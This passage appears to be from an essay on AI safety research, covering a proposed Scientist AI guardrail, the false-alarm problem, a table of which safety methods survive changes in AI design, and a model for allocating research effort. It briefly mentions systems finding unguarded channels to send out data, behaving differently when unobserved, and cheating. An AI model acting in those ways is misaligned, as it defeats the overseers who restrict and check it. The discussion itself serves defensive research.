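Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a system that would estimate the probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions, but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks what another AI system is about to do.

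The guardrail would consider many theories T that might explain the data D, and weight each by how well it does so:

Pr(harm | action, D) = Σ Pr(harm | action, T)·Pr(T | D)

Suppose an AI agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant, and there are three theories of how the plant works.

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Probability of harm if it is | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
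| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 0.40% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 5.00% |

A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The average across the theories is about 5.5%, almost all of it from the least likely theory. If the guardrail blocks any action with an average risk above 1%, it blocks this one.

TabPFN approximates the same kind of average for tables, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite its first version as a sign that the approach is becoming feasible. But TabPFN predicts one column of a table, while a guardrail must recognise many kinds of harm in situations nobody has listed. Averaging over the guardrail's theories won't help if none of them includes the danger.

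False alarms could also make a guardrail impractical. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guardrail stops 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it would correctly stop 99 and wrongly stop 999, so users might switch it off.

A Scientist AI may also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build agents despite the risks, which is why they suggest the guardrail. Their paper is a proposal, so it can't show whether a system without goals would be useful enough to compete with agents.

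### Which safety work would survive a change of method?

We can judge how risky concentration is by asking what each kind of safety work assumes. The table covers three possible changes. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has built all of these systems.

| Safety work | Main assumption | Models reason in vectors instead of text | Models keep learning after release | Reward replaces imitation of people |
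|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring written reasoning | The reasoning is readable | Fails | Still works | Probably fails |
| Testing before release | Weights stay fixed | Still works | Results go out of date | Still works |
| Training on ratings or written principles | Pretraining has taught human concepts | Still works | May wear off | Probably fails |
| Interpreting internal signals | Concepts have a stable form in the network | May still work | Needs repeating | Unclear |
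| Restricting and recording a system's actions | The system acts only through known channels | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model and specification are adequate | Still works | Works if the verifier checks each action | Still works |

Reading a model's reasoning is among the most useful but most fragile safety methods today. Restricting what a system can do assumes much less about how the system works. For example, a rule that a program may not send data outside a company's network applies to any kind of AI, although a more capable system may find a channel that the engineers overlooked.

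Some work on language models would also partly transfer to other kinds of systems. A test for hidden abilities may need new questions for a brain-like system, but researchers could reuse its statistical methods and check, as they do with language models, whether the system behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching.

A simple model shows how much effort to spend on other methods. Let p be the probability that dangerous AI will be a language model, and x the share of research on language models. If each doubling of effort on a method adds the same benefit, the expected value is

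V = p·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − x)

plus a constant. This is highest when x = p, so a field that thought language models 80% likely would spend a fifth of its effort on alternatives. Arb Research's count, in which 72% of agendas need a large trained network, would not look excessive by this standard. But agendas differ greatly in staff and money, and a large trained network need not be a language model.

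Another assumption of the model is that work on one method is useless for the other. Researchers can reduce the risk that their work won't transfer by repeating experiments on a second kind of system. For instance, someone who finds a way to detect cheating in a language model could try it on a game-playing program that learned from reward alone. If the technique works on both, it probably doesn't depend on the system having learned to imitate human text.
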